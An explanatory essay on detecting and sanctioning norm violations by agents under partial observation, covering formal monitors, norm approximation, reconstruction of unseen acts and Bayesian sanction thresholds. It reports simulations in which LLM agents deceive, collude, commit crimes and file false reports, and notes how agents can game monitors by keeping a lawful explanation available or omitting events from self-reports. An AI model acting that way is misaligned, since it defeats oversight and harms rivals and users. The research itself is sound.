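# Detecting and Sanctioning Norm Violations under Partial Observation, and Norms as Processes of Agreement

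## What is a norm violation, and why might it go unseen?

In the study of multi-agent systems, a norm is a standard of conduct that agents can break and that others in their group back with sanctions. An agent is anything that chooses its own actions, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a piece of software. Speed limits, library due dates and a website's ban on deceptive advertising are all norms. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) places norms in social reality, alongside money and ownership. They exist because people jointly accept them, and they do not physically hold anyone back. An individual alone can therefore have habits but no norms.

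An agent violates a norm in force when it does what the norm forbids or fails to do what the norm requires. A monitor observes agents and checks their conduct against norms. It may be an institution, a program or another agent. A sanction is a penalty that others impose on an agent because they judge that it violated a norm.

### Gates and fines

A railway can deal with fare-dodging by installing gates that open only for a ticket, or by leaving the platform open and fining the passengers it catches without one. Researchers call the first approach regimentation, because it makes the violation impossible, and the second enforcement, because it allows the violation and responds afterwards. Dastani, Grossi and colleagues use both in one small program in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*. The program fines a simulated passenger 10 euros for being on the platform without a ticket,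 and blocks any attempt to board the train without one.

Regimentation works very well where a designer can build a check that blocks violations. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town of agents built on a large language model, with a software rule that blocked crimes such as punching and stealing before they took effect. Across 18 runs, the rule blocked 341 attempts and no crime occurred. The researchers had designed the system they were testing, though they registered their plans in advance and published every run. The rule could detect a punch because agents punched by calling a named software tool, but it could not detect whether a message misled its reader.

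Gates are harder to build in an open system, which outsiders can join and leave more or less at will, because the designer does not know what the newcomers want or how well they were programmed. Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2013), in *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems*, add that gates suit prohibitions far better than obligations. A designer can disable a forbidden action, but an outside agent left with only the obligatory action may still do nothing. Some violations are also desirable. British drivers must keep to the left, but a driver who finds the left lane blocked by a landslip should carefully go round it on the right. Norms can also conflict, and a designer who cannot foresee every conflict may prefer to leave the choice to the agents.

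So open systems need enforcement for at least some of their norms. Unlike a gate, enforcement can only respond to violations that somebody detects.

### The parts of a norm

Checking conduct against a norm requires knowing exactly when the norm applies and what would break it. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) represents each norm as a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline, and a sanction. An obligation is written (cond, O(φ), d, san) and a prohibition is written (cond, P(φ), d, san), where φ describes the required or forbidden state of affairs.

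Their running example is a speed limit of 60 miles per hour between positions 1 and 3 on a ring road. Written as a prohibition, the norm applies on the condition that a car is at position 1, forbids driving faster than 60 at position 2, and has position 3 as its deadline. Suppose the sanction is a fine. The norm comes into force for a car when it reaches position 1 and stays in force after the car has moved on. A driver who does 60 at position 2 and then reaches position 3 has obeyed, and the norm lapses. A driver who does 70 at position 2 violates the norm at that moment and owes the fine.

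The same limit can also be written as an obligation to be at position 2 doing 60 before reaching position 3. The same drivers break it, but the violation now occurs later, at position 3, which is the deadline for complying.

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, state the tests for a sequence of states s₁, s₂, …, sₘ:

- The sequence violates a prohibition if the condition holds at some state sᵢ, the forbidden thing holds at sⱼ (the same state or a later one), and the deadline holds at no state between them.
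- The sequence violates an obligation if the condition holds at some sᵢ, the deadline holds at sⱼ (the same state or a later one), and the required thing holds at no state from sᵢ to sⱼ.

It follows that nobody can violate an obligation whose deadline never arrives, which is why "return the book some day" is a poor library rule. It also follows that a violation depends on several facts, often from different moments. If a speed limit applies only to cars that passed position 1, recording a car at 70 at position 2 is not enough to prove a violation. When a monitor can see all the relevant facts, checking for a violation is easy, because a program can read the sequence once, from start to finish, and has to remember only whether the norm is currently in force.

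A norm's sanction can change without changing what the norm forbids. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, imagine a speed limit of 15 kilometres per hour with a fine of 10,000 euros. If the fine is cut to 5 euros, the same speeds are still forbidden, but more drivers have reason to break the limit. Sanctions also differ in purpose. Derakhshan and colleagues contrast a fine for tax evasion, which should be heavy enough to cancel the gain from evading, with a library fine, which compensates the library and may leave it better off if nobody else wanted the book.

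Most norms govern acts, even when the people who made them care about outcomes. Park managers who want healthy grass forbid walking on it, because visitors can control where they walk and can be sure they have complied. Regulating acts helps the agents, but it means the monitor must detect acts that may be over in seconds.

### What monitors and agents cannot see

Alechina and colleagues describe enforcement as a cycle. At each step, the system works out which norms have just come into force, checks whether agents have obeyed or violated those already in force, and sanctions violations. The station program makes the checking step explicit. One rule declares that a plain fact about the world, that a passenger is on the platform without a ticket, counts as a violation. A second rule turns the violation into a new plain fact, that the passenger is 10 euros poorer. Dastani and colleagues assume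 that the program observes all agents' actions in the station, so it fines every violation.

Outside such programs, a monitor usually works under partial observation, meaning that it sees only some of the acts and facts that bear on a norm. Often full coverage costs too much, as it would with cameras along the whole of a long motorway. Sometimes the relevant fact is hard for a machine to recognise. A university can automatically check that a lecturer sent each student a grade and some minimum amount of text, but it is harder to automate the check that the text was proper feedback. Other acts happen where the monitor cannot see them. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, give the example of black-market sales, which the authorities do not witness, although they can trace the money laundering that follows.

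Criado and Such also give a small example. Three robots serve six offices, and a norm forbids any robot to move into an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. In a single step all three robots move, two of them through unwatched corridors into an occupied office. The monitor records only the third robot's move, which complied with the norm. If the monitor relies only on what it directly observed, it finds no violation and sanctions nobody.

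Agents work under partial observation too. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated a social media platform on which 16 to 64 marketing agents competed for votes and could report one another for breaking advertising rules. Each round, an agent saw its own score and the 4, 8 or 16 most popular posts from the previous round, depending on the run. If few users liked a deceptive post, most of the agents that might have reported it would not have seen it. An agent may also be unsure about the monitor. For example, a driver deciding whether to speed may not know where the cameras are, and so where the official limit is enforced.

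Partial observation leads to two kinds of mistake. A missed violation is one that the monitor fails to detect, like the two robots' moves. A false sanction is one imposed on an agent that complied. Ye and Steinhardt produced many false sanctions with a crude mechanism that expelled any agent as soon as another reported it. Half of the agents in each simulation were inclined to break the rules, and some of them filed false reports to get rid of competitors. In two of the three simulated settings, the mechanism removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators.

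Reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other when the evidence stays the same. A platform that acted only on reports with solid proof would expel fewer innocent agents but let more guilty ones stay. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake, but gathering it takes resources.

### Four uncertainties

Seeing more does not remove every doubt about a violation. For example, a delivery robot might work in an office building where robots must keep out of the corridor beside a third-floor laboratory while the laboratory is running a test. The owner of a robot that enters during a test pays a fine. No camera covers the corridor, but during a test one camera records the robot leaving the lift, and another records it at the far end of the floor ninety seconds later.

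The most obvious uncertainty is about what the robot did. It may have used the corridor or taken the longer route. Ninety seconds is fast for the longer route, but possible. More cameras would settle this. Without them, the monitor has to reason from what it observed, and logicians have worked out how much such reasoning can prove.

Now suppose a complete video shows the robot rolling its front wheels over the corridor's threshold, stopping, and turning back. Whether it "entered" depends on what the norm means. Each agent has its own reading of a norm, its way of sorting acts into permitted and forbidden, and two honest agents can read "enter" differently. A norm written as a formula fixes the answer in advance. On a rival view, the norm is a continuing process of agreement in which the agents keep working out the answer. The problem has grown with language-model agents. *Contemporary Agent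 Technology* (2025) contrasts their norms, which people rarely express in formal logic, with the rigid, logic-based norms of classic multi-agent systems. Ye and Steinhardt had one language model judge which agents had broken the rules, then checked its work with a more expensive model. The two agreed on 81 to 89 percent of agents. Some of the disagreement was error, since the cheaper model tended to overlook violations, but rules against things like "deceptive" claims also leave room for honest disagreement.

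Even if everyone accepts that the robot violated the norm by driving the full length of the corridor, it still matters why it did so. If the building never announced that a test had begun, the robot has an excuse, which is a reason why an agent could not have complied or could not have known that it should. If it was carrying a defibrillator to somebody who had collapsed, it has a justification, which is a reason why violating the norm was the right thing to do in the circumstances. Neither reason would be visible on the video. Motives can be obscure even to an agent's owner. Some of the rule-breakers in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations had been prompted to win at all costs. Others had only been trained on bad medical advice or insecure code, and broke advertising rules they had been instructed to follow.

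Finally, it matters whose verdict counts. A verdict is the judgement that an act did or did not violate a norm. The building's manager may find against the robot while the robot's owner produces a log that clears it, and the complaint may have come from a rival delivery firm. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested an extreme version by dividing simulated agents among three organisations and letting one organisation run the central record used to decide all complaints. When that host cheated, it upheld none of 42 complaints against its own agents and all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating produced no false convictions in 10 runs. Both arrangements kept a record of what the agents had done, but they differed in who had the power to interpret it.

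### Where the research comes from

Several fields have studied these problems, mostly separately. Law and economics contributed the idea that sanctions deter violations by making the expected penalty larger than the gain. Studies of human offenders suggest that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment, and certainty is usually low. In New South Wales, according to figures cited by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, legal action begins within 90 days for about 30 percent of non-domestic assaults and about 21 percent of thefts from a person. Game theorists have studied how punishment by peers and the wish for a good reputation can sustain cooperation without a central authority.

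Computer scientists began studying norms as a way to coordinate independent programs. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces this work from the "social laws" of the mid-1990s, which were constraints that a designer imposed on all agents, to normative multi-agent systems. This field treats norms as explicit objects that agents can reason about, break and revise. Dagstuhl seminars in 2007, 2009 and 2012 helped define it. Detecting violations in open systems remains one of the field's technical bottlenecks.

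Agents built on language models have renewed interest in these questions, partly because different owners now release them into the same markets and platforms, where no owner controls the others' agents. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that earlier researchers knew how their agents processed norms because they had built them, whereas the mechanisms inside a language model may be unknown to the people studying it.

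Telling such agents the rules is not always enough. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had language models run competing firms that could profit by quietly dividing up markets. Without any governance, severe collusion occurred in half of the runs. Prohibiting it in the prompt did not reliably reduce it, but a published scheme of monitoring and sanctions cut the figure to 5.6 percent.

Sanctions had much less effect in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town. In one study, a single agent whose prompt had steered it toward crime received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The other agents committed fewer crimes in most comparisons when reports came with proof from the record. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but a fine gives a profit-seeking firm an obvious reason to change its behavior,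 while an agent playing a criminal may have no reason to stop after a sanction.

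## What can a monitor prove about acts it did not see?

The delivery robot that crossed the third floor in ninety seconds probably used the forbidden corridor, but the camera records also fit a history in which it complied by taking the longer route. If a monitor must never accuse a compliant agent, it can report a violation only when every history that fits its observations contains one, so it would not report this robot.

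A designer can enable a monitor to prove more without relaxing the test. The designer can weaken the norm until the monitor can check it, pool the observations of several monitors, or work out unseen acts from what happened before and after them.

### Histories that look alike

Alechina and colleagues describe a monitor by its queries, the yes-or-no questions it can ask about the world at each moment. Two states are indistinguishable to the monitor if every query has the same answer in both. Two histories are indistinguishable if their states are indistinguishable at every step. The queries therefore sort all possible histories into groups, and the monitor can tell which group the actual history belongs to, but not which history in that group it is.

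For a given norm, the monitor gives one of three answers:

- "violated", if every history in the group violates the norm;
- "obeyed", if no history in the group violates it;
- "undefined", if some do and some do not.

A monitor is perfect for a norm if it never has to return "undefined". A monitor that is perfect for one norm may be imperfect for another. It is certain to be perfect for a given norm if its queries can express the norm's condition, its deadline, and the state of affairs it requires or forbids. Adding queries never makes a monitor worse, because extra queries can split a group of histories but never merge two groups.

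The ring road, where the limit is 60 miles per hour, shows how a monitor can fail to prove a violation. Suppose cars drive at 60, 70 or 80. The monitor can always identify a car's position, but its camera can't distinguish 60 from 70. It only detects whether the car is doing one of those two speeds, so a "no" at position 2 means that the car is doing 80.

| Speed at position 2 | Is it 60 or 70? | Did the car break the limit? | Monitor's answer |
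|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | yes | no | undefined |
| 70 | yes | yes | undefined |
| 80 | no | yes | violated |

The monitor catches only drivers going 80. It also cannot clear anyone who completes the stretch, because it cannot tell a driver going 60 from one going 70.

An "undefined" answer can be temporary. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a monitor's answers in terms of what an observer knows, meaning what holds in every history that fits the observations so far. Bollig's examples concern a system that repeats the same signal and may suffer a hidden error. If the error always changes the signal soon afterwards, an observer who waits will detect it, and the error is called diagnosable. If the signal never changes, the error is opaque, and waiting doesn't help. In an intermediate case, the signal always changes eventually, so the observer will learn of every error, but there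 is no limit on how long that may take.

The same distinction applies to hidden violations. A black-market sale is diagnosable if the seller must always launder the proceeds through a bank that the authorities watch, but it stays hidden if the seller can spend the cash unnoticed. A designer with a good model of the system can check in advance whether violations of a norm are likely to be diagnosable.

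### Weakening the norm

If the camera cannot perfectly monitor a limit of 60, the designer can look for a limit that it can. Alechina and colleagues search for a replacement norm that the monitor tracks perfectly and that agents can violate only by also violating the original, so no driver who obeys the original limit is fined. The best such norm misses the fewest violations of the original.

To build it, they approximate each part of the norm using only the monitor's queries. Let φ be a formula such as "the car is at position 2 and doing 60". Let θ stand for any kind of state that the monitor can tell apart from the others, and let val(φ) be the set of complete descriptions of the world in which φ is true. Then:

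- the inner approximation φ⁻ joins with "or" every θ for which val(θ) ⊆ val(φ), so it covers the observations that guarantee φ;
- the outer approximation φ⁺ joins with "or" every θ for which val(θ) ∩ val(φ) ≠ ∅, so it covers the observations that are compatible with φ.

The monitor on the ring road can distinguish two kinds of state at position 2. In θ₁ the car is doing 60 or 70, and in θ₂ it is doing neither. No observation guarantees that the car is at position 2 doing 60, so φ⁻ is a formula that is never true. Only θ₁ is compatible with it, so φ⁺ is θ₁. (Alechina and colleagues print θ₂ at this point, but θ₁ follows from their definition.)

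Their main theorem gives the best replacement for each type of norm. Leaving out the sanction, which does not change:

- an obligation (c, O(φ), d) becomes (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻);
- a prohibition (c, P(φ), d) becomes (c⁻, P(φ⁻), d⁺).

Every change gives the agent the benefit of the doubt. The new obligation comes into force only when its condition certainly holds. Anything that might count as doing what it requires fulfills it, and its deadline counts as passed only when it has certainly arrived. The new prohibition covers only what is certainly forbidden and lapses as soon as its deadline might have arrived.

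On the ring road, the condition and the deadline stay the same because the monitor can identify positions exactly. The obligation to be at position 2 doing 60 becomes an obligation to be there doing 60 or 70, and the prohibition on doing 70 or 80 becomes a prohibition on doing 80. Both changes turn the limit of 60 into an enforceable limit of 70. The monitor now answers "obeyed" for drivers at either 60 or 70.

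The replacement norm is optimal because it catches every violation caught by any other norm that uses only the monitor's queries and never accuses a compliant agent. The theorem requires the guarantee to hold in every system that fits some basic background facts, such as that a car has only one speed at a time. Alechina and colleagues chose this requirement so that norms would not depend on accidents of the current system. For example, if every route to an unobservable condition happens to pass through an observable place, a designer could use that place as a stand-in for the condition, but it would fail once someone opened a route around it. The drawback of the requirement is that the method ignores knowledge about which moves agents can make.

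Computing the replacement can take a very long time. The number of kinds of state can double with every query, so 20 queries can produce about a million. Alechina and colleagues show that a shortcut is unlikely, because their problem is at least as hard as interpolation. Given a valid implication from φ to ψ, interpolation means finding a formula that follows from φ, implies ψ, and uses only the vocabulary they share. If the monitor's queries are exactly that shared vocabulary, the outer approximation of φ is a solution. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, some solutions are exponentially longer than the implication, so even writing them down takes exponential time. The designer only has to do this computation once, before the monitor starts work.

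Agents can also use the replacement norm to learn what the monitor actually enforces. But drivers who learn that they can go 70 without being sanctioned have less reason to keep to 60, so publishing the replacement could increase violations of the original norm.

### Combining monitors

Designers cannot change some norms. As Criado and Such point out, an online marketplace cannot rewrite trading law to suit its software. In *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013) keep the norm unchanged and combine monitors.

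They treat a monitor m as a function. For each history r that might occur, m(r) is the set of histories that the monitor would then consider possible. The monitor detects a violation when every history in m(r) violates the norm. To combine two monitors, one keeps only the histories that both consider possible:

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(r) = m₁(r) ∩ m₂(r)

Their smallest example amounts to a rule that exactly one of two lamps must be on. One monitor sees only the red lamp and another sees only the green lamp. Suppose both lamps are on, which violates the rule. The red monitor's observation fits two histories, "both on" and "only red on", so it cannot prove a violation. The green monitor's observation fits "both on" and "only green on", so it cannot prove one either. Only "both on" fits both observations, so together the monitors prove the violation. A single monitor that could only check whether both lamps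 are on would catch this violation but miss the one where both are off, because it could not distinguish that from exactly one lamp being on.

In a more realistic example, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the cars must never be on the stretch together. A monitor that checks only whether the left car gets across first will miss violations where both cars enter and leave at the same moment. Bulling and colleagues instead combine three monitors, one for each way the left car can break the norm as it enters: while the right car is still waiting, while the right car is on the stretch, or at the same moment as the right car. Together the three monitors detect every violation, though none does so alone.

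Adding monitors is safe as long as none of them rules out what really happened. The true history then remains among those that all the monitors leave possible, so if all of those histories are violations, the true one is too. But if even one monitor, such as a noisy camera, rules out the true history, the others cannot restore it, and an innocent agent may be convicted.

Bulling and colleagues prove that checking whether a given combination of monitors detects every violation of a norm is PSPACE-complete. Checking whether some selection from a stock of monitors does so is also PSPACE-complete. These problems can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

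Monitors must also share what they observe, since no single monitor sees enough to prove a violation. Testerink, Bulling and Dastani, in *A Model for Collaborative Runtime Verification*, propose a network of local monitors that pass information to one another. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, monitored a simulated surveillance swarm of four robots under rules that applied to the swarm as a whole, such as a cap on its total emissions. Monitors that each checked one robot, without exchanging information, reported no violation in any of the nine incidents, because every robot was within its own limits while the swarm was breaking the rules.

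### Reconstructing unseen acts

Criado and Such keep the norm and the cameras the same but give the monitor a model of the world. For each act, the model lists what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. The monitor uses this model and the acts it saw to infer what the unseen agents must have done.

In one example, three robots must not enter occupied offices. An office counts as occupied if another robot is in it when the move begins. The robots r1, r2 and r3 start in offices a, d and e, and the cameras cover only the corridors between a and b, b and c, and b and f.

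In the first step, a camera records r1 moving from a to b. Out of sight, r2 moves from d to a and r3 moves from e to a. Both violate the norm, because r1 was in a when they set off. In the second step, cameras record r1 moving from b to c and r3 moving from a to b. (This recorded move by r3 also breaks the norm, since r1 was still in b when r3 set off.) The monitor can now reason backwards about the first step:

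1. A robot can leave an office only if it is there, and r3 left a in the second step. So r3 was in a at the end of the first step.
2. r3 began in e, where the corridors lead to a, d and f. Only a move to a would have put it in a, so that is what it did.
3. r1 occupied a at the time. The monitor has therefore proved that r3 violated the norm, and it knows by which act.
4. r2 began in d, where the corridors lead only to a and e. Nothing that the cameras recorded shows which one it took.
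5. r1 occupied a and r3 occupied e. Whichever way r2 went, it violated the norm.

Criado and Such call r3's violation identified, because the monitor knows the act, and r2's violation discovered, because the monitor knows only that some violation took place. The monitor may still need an act to put on record. Criado and Such suggest that a system with a presumption of innocence should pick the act that breaks the least important norm. In their worked example the monitor records a move from d to e, although r2 really went to a. The mistake is harmless here, since both moves break the same norm. It would matter if r2 owed a larger fine for one of them. (r2 had no lawful move at all, so whether it deserves blame is a separate question.)

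The method has two versions. Full reconstruction searches every combination of acts that the unseen agents could have performed together. It discards the combinations that contradict what the monitor knows and accepts an act as proved only if it appears in every remaining combination. In the example, two combinations remain, and r3's move to a appears in both. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unseen agents. Ten unseen robots with three possible moves each give 59,049 combinations, and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

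Approximate reconstruction considers the agents one at a time. If an unseen agent has only one possible act, the monitor accepts that act, updates what it knows, and rechecks the remaining agents. If an agent has several possible acts and all of them are forbidden, the monitor reports a discovered violation. The worst-case running time is proportional to |Ag|² × |D| × I, where |Ag| is the number of agents, |D| is the number of types of act, and I is the largest number of ways to carry out any one type. This is manageable even for hundreds of agents. The approximation loses some clues from acts that depend on each other. For example, if it takes two robots to lift a crate, the full search can use one robot's absence to show that the other did not lift it.

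### How much reconstruction finds

Criado and Such tested the method in simulated buildings with 3 to 500 offices and 2 to 250 robots. They placed corridors and cameras at random, and each robot chose a random available move at every step. They ran each simulation for 100 steps and repeated it 100 times. The table gives the share of all violations that each monitor detected.

| Corridors with cameras | Observation alone | Approximate reconstruction: identified | Approximate reconstruction: discovered |
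|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

With cameras in a fifth of the corridors, reconstruction doubled the number of violations detected, largely because it could show that a violation had occurred without identifying the act. With more cameras, it identified many more acts.

Full reconstruction was too slow for the large buildings, so Criado and Such compared it with approximate reconstruction in buildings with at most ten offices and five robots. With cameras in 40 percent of the corridors, observation alone detected 32 percent of violations and full reconstruction detected 68 percent. Approximate reconstruction detected 67 percent and discovered another 5 percent. It did so well because there was only one norm and the robots' moves did not depend on each other.

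Approximate reconstruction helped much more when the robots had little choice of route. In a large building with only as many corridors as offices, it identified 98 percent of violations, against 51 percent for observation alone. When corridors joined every pair of offices, it identified 49 percent and discovered 7 percent, against 42 percent for observation alone. A monitor can infer much less about an agent with many options, which is discouraging for monitoring agents built on language models, since they can write almost any message.

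A second set of experiments used randomly generated worlds with several obligations and prohibitions, and with acts that could depend on one another. Here approximate reconstruction fell somewhat behind full reconstruction. In small worlds where the monitor saw 40 percent of acts, observation alone detected 32 percent of violations, approximate reconstruction 45 percent, and full reconstruction 56 percent. In the larger worlds, where Criado and Such did not run full reconstruction, approximate reconstruction identified 62 percent and discovered another 6 percent, compared with 35 percent for observation alone.

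These results probably overstate how well the method would catch real violators. The simulated robots broke the norm by accident, because they moved at random. A robot that wanted to enter occupied offices without being caught would use unwatched corridors, at times when it could have made a lawful move instead. The simulated worlds also followed the monitor's model exactly, so the experiments measure how many violations the method finds but do not test whether its accusations would still be right if the model were wrong.

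### How a proof can go wrong

The case against r2 depends on an assumption in Criado and Such's example that every robot moves to another office at every step. Real robots can usually wait. If r2 could have stayed in office d, it would have had a lawful option, and the monitor could not have concluded anything about it. A monitor that wrongly assumed that robots never wait would accuse every robot that stayed still in r2's position. The case against r3 would hold even if robots could wait, because a camera recorded it leaving office a.

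Criado and Such also assume that acts are deterministic (the same act in the same situation always has the same result) and that only the agents' acts change the world. If a caretaker had carried r3 from e to a, the monitor would have convicted r3 of a move it never made. They note that a monitor able to observe changes in the world directly, as well as acts, would not need the second assumption.

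Missing information does less harm than false information. A monitor without the robots' starting positions can still work out where they are as they pass the cameras, though it can prove less until then. The guarantee against false accusations no longer holds when the monitor treats something false as certain.

Faulty observations can also lead the monitor to convict an innocent robot. Suppose that r3 had lawfully moved from e to f, and that the robot recorded leaving a in the second step was really r2, which the camera misread as r3. The monitor would reason as before and convict r3. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) classifies the ways in which a stream of observations can become unreliable. Events may go missing, arrive in the wrong order, appear twice, or change into different events. For example, messages from the Mars Science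 Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and lost data from drones can cause spurious readings. The paper develops a logic for working out which properties a monitor can still check reliably under each kind of noise.

If the designer knows what kind of noise to expect, the strict test can allow for it. The monitor adds to its list every history that could have produced the observations given that noise, and accuses only if every history on the list is a violation. In *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020) construct a monitor that produces no false positives on streams with missing events. But a longer list makes violations harder to prove. If cameras sometimes confused r2 with r3, the monitor could no longer prove that r3 had been in a.

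Noise can also be deliberate. Kekatos and colleagues consider an attacker who can delay or block reports but cannot forge them. A report that arrives can still prove a violation, but the absence of reports does not prove compliance. Suppose two robots together exceed the swarm's emissions limit, and the attacker blocks the report from one of them. The monitor receives the same messages as it would if that robot had emitted nothing, so whether it reports compliance or a violation, it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

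Kekatos and colleagues turn this example into a theorem. If proving a violation requires evidence from at least two sources, and messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, then no monitor can do all three of the following: avoid false answers, always give a definite answer, and meet every deadline. A monitor that avoids false answers and meets every deadline must therefore sometimes answer "unknown".

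A monitor can reduce how often it has to answer "unknown". In the swarm, each robot numbered its reports and regularly sent a short summary containing the latest number. A gap in the numbers proved that a report was missing, and a missing summary suggested that the robot had been cut off. The summaries took up 24 of the 364 bytes that each robot sent per reporting period. When Kekatos and colleagues removed them to save bandwidth, the monitor wrongly gave the all-clear in 25 of 72 checks. With the summaries, it never wrongly gave the all-clear, but it answered "unknown" in 26 of 69 checks.

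The monitor also needed information on which robots were still in the swarm, because silence alone does not distinguish a robot that has left from one that an attacker has silenced. In tests where one robot either left or fell silent, a monitor that treated silence as departure gave 24 false all-clears. A monitor that treated silent robots as still present gave none, but it left 27 questions open that a notice of departure would have settled. The scheme relies on robots reporting their own activity honestly. A robot that leaves something out of its reports creates no gap in the numbers, and only an independent witness can expose the omission.

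Finally, every method here needs a precise norm and clear facts to apply it to. Somebody must already have decided what counts as "in office a", or as proper feedback to a student. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) makes this step explicit in a test where a language model has to find the violations in a sequence of actions. The model receives a description of the true state of the world at each step from what the paper calls a trusted labelling function, and must accept it without question. Real monitors rarely have such a source. If two agents disagree about whether a robot with its front wheels over the threshold has "entered" a corridor, a proof that assumes the robot entered will not settle their disagreement.

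### The price of never accusing wrongly

A monitor that always answers "undefined" never makes a false accusation, so monitors that avoid false accusations should be judged by how many violations they still catch. In Criado and Such's large buildings, with cameras in a fifth of the corridors, the better monitor missed 77 percent of violations. On the ring road, the monitor catches none of the drivers going 70.

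The monitor also misses some agents' violations more often than others'. A driver who sometimes does 80 will eventually be fined, while one who always does 70 never will, even after breaking the limit a thousand times. Repeated "undefined" answers don't prove a violation, however many there are, if each one has an innocent explanation. Agents that know how the monitor works can exploit this by making sure a lawful alternative always fits the evidence.

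The strict test also treats all innocent explanations alike, however unlikely. The result for the delivery robot is the same whether robots finish the longer route in ninety seconds on half their trips or on one in ten thousand. An enforcer willing to impose an occasional false sanction can take that difference into account.

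## How sure should an enforcer be before it sanctions, and how hard should it sanction?

The probability that the delivery robot broke the norm, given its ninety-second crossing, depends on how common violations are and how often lawful trips are that fast. Suppose that 5 percent of robots crossing the third floor use the forbidden corridor, and that the corridor always takes ninety seconds. If half of lawful trips by the longer route also take ninety seconds, there is about a 10 percent chance that a robot with that time broke the norm. If only one lawful trip in ten thousand is that fast, the chance is 99.8 percent. An enforcer that reasons with probabilities would fine the robot in the second case but not in the first.

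### How much an alarm proves

An enforcer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely it is that an alarm marks a real violation. For example, a detector might raise an alarm for 90 percent of violations (its hit rate) and 10 percent of compliant acts (its false-alarm rate), in a system where 5 percent of acts are violations. Out of 1,000 acts, 50 are violations, and they set off 45 alarms. The other 950 acts are compliant, and they set off 95 alarms. Of the 140 alarms, 45 are real, so the chance that any one alarm marks a violation is about 32 percent. Most alarms are false because compliant acts are much more common than violations.

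With several alarms, it is easier to use odds. Before any alarm, the odds of a violation are 1 to 19. Each alarm multiplies the odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 9 here:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

One alarm raises the odds of a violation to 9 to 19, a 32 percent chance. A second alarm from an independent detector raises the odds to 81 to 19, an 81 percent chance, and a third raises the chance to 97 percent.

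A second alarm is much stronger evidence if its errors are independent of the first's. If low sun makes two neighbouring cameras misread the same number plate, the second alarm adds very little. The enforcer must also know roughly how common violations are. If only 1 percent of acts were violations, the chance of a violation after two independent alarms would be 45 percent instead of 81 percent.

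### The threshold for a sanction

Whether 81 percent is enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let F be the cost of a false sanction, M the cost of a missed violation, and p the chance that the agent violated the norm. Sanctioning has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and letting the agent go has an expected cost of pM. The enforcer should sanction when letting go costs more, which happens when

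p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, which roughly matches the "preponderance of the evidence" standard in civil law. Criminal lawyers usually consider false convictions much worse than false acquittals. *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) collects some well-known ratios. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo, citing Lord Hale, put the number at five, and Benjamin Franklin put it at a hundred. If these ratios measure how much worse a false sanction is than a missed violation, the thresholds are 91 percent for Blackstone, 83 percent for Hale and 99 percent for Franklin. In the example, two alarms would meet none of these thresholds, and three would meet all but Franklin's.

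Harsher sanctions call for stronger evidence because they do more harm when imposed by mistake. Permanently removing an innocent agent from a platform, for example, does more harm than suspending it for a day. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulated social media platform, removal was the only penalty. They suggest that later designs could temporarily suspend agents or throttle them by limiting how often they can act or how many users see their posts.

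People don't seem to follow the formula closely. Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, ran a laboratory game in which one player could take from another and a third player could punish the taker on uncertain evidence. The quality of the evidence affected how likely the third player was to punish, but the size of the sanction and the amount of harm did not, even though both should change the threshold. Courts behave similarly when they apply one standard of proof to minor and serious crimes.

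### What it takes to deter a violation

The threshold takes the number of violations as given, but agents that expect sanctions may violate less. Suppose that an agent gains g by violating a norm. Let h be the detector's hit rate, f its false-alarm rate, and s the sanction that follows every alarm. A violator can expect g − hs. A compliant agent can expect −fs, because it sometimes pays for a false alarm. Compliance is at least as good as violation when −fs ≥ g − hs, which rearranges to

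(h − f)s ≥ g

The smallest sanction that deters is therefore g / (h − f). At that level, each compliant agent loses an average of fg / (h − f) per round.

An old argument in law and economics holds that an enforcer can save money on detection by making sanctions more severe. The deterrence condition shows when this works:

| Detection | h | f | Sanction needed | Average cost to a compliant agent per round |
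|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original detector | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.25g | 0.125g |
| A detector that misses more violations | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5g | 0.5g |
| The original detector, used on a third of acts | 0.3 | 0.033 | 3.75g | 0.125g |
| Two independent alarms required | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.25g | 0.0125g |

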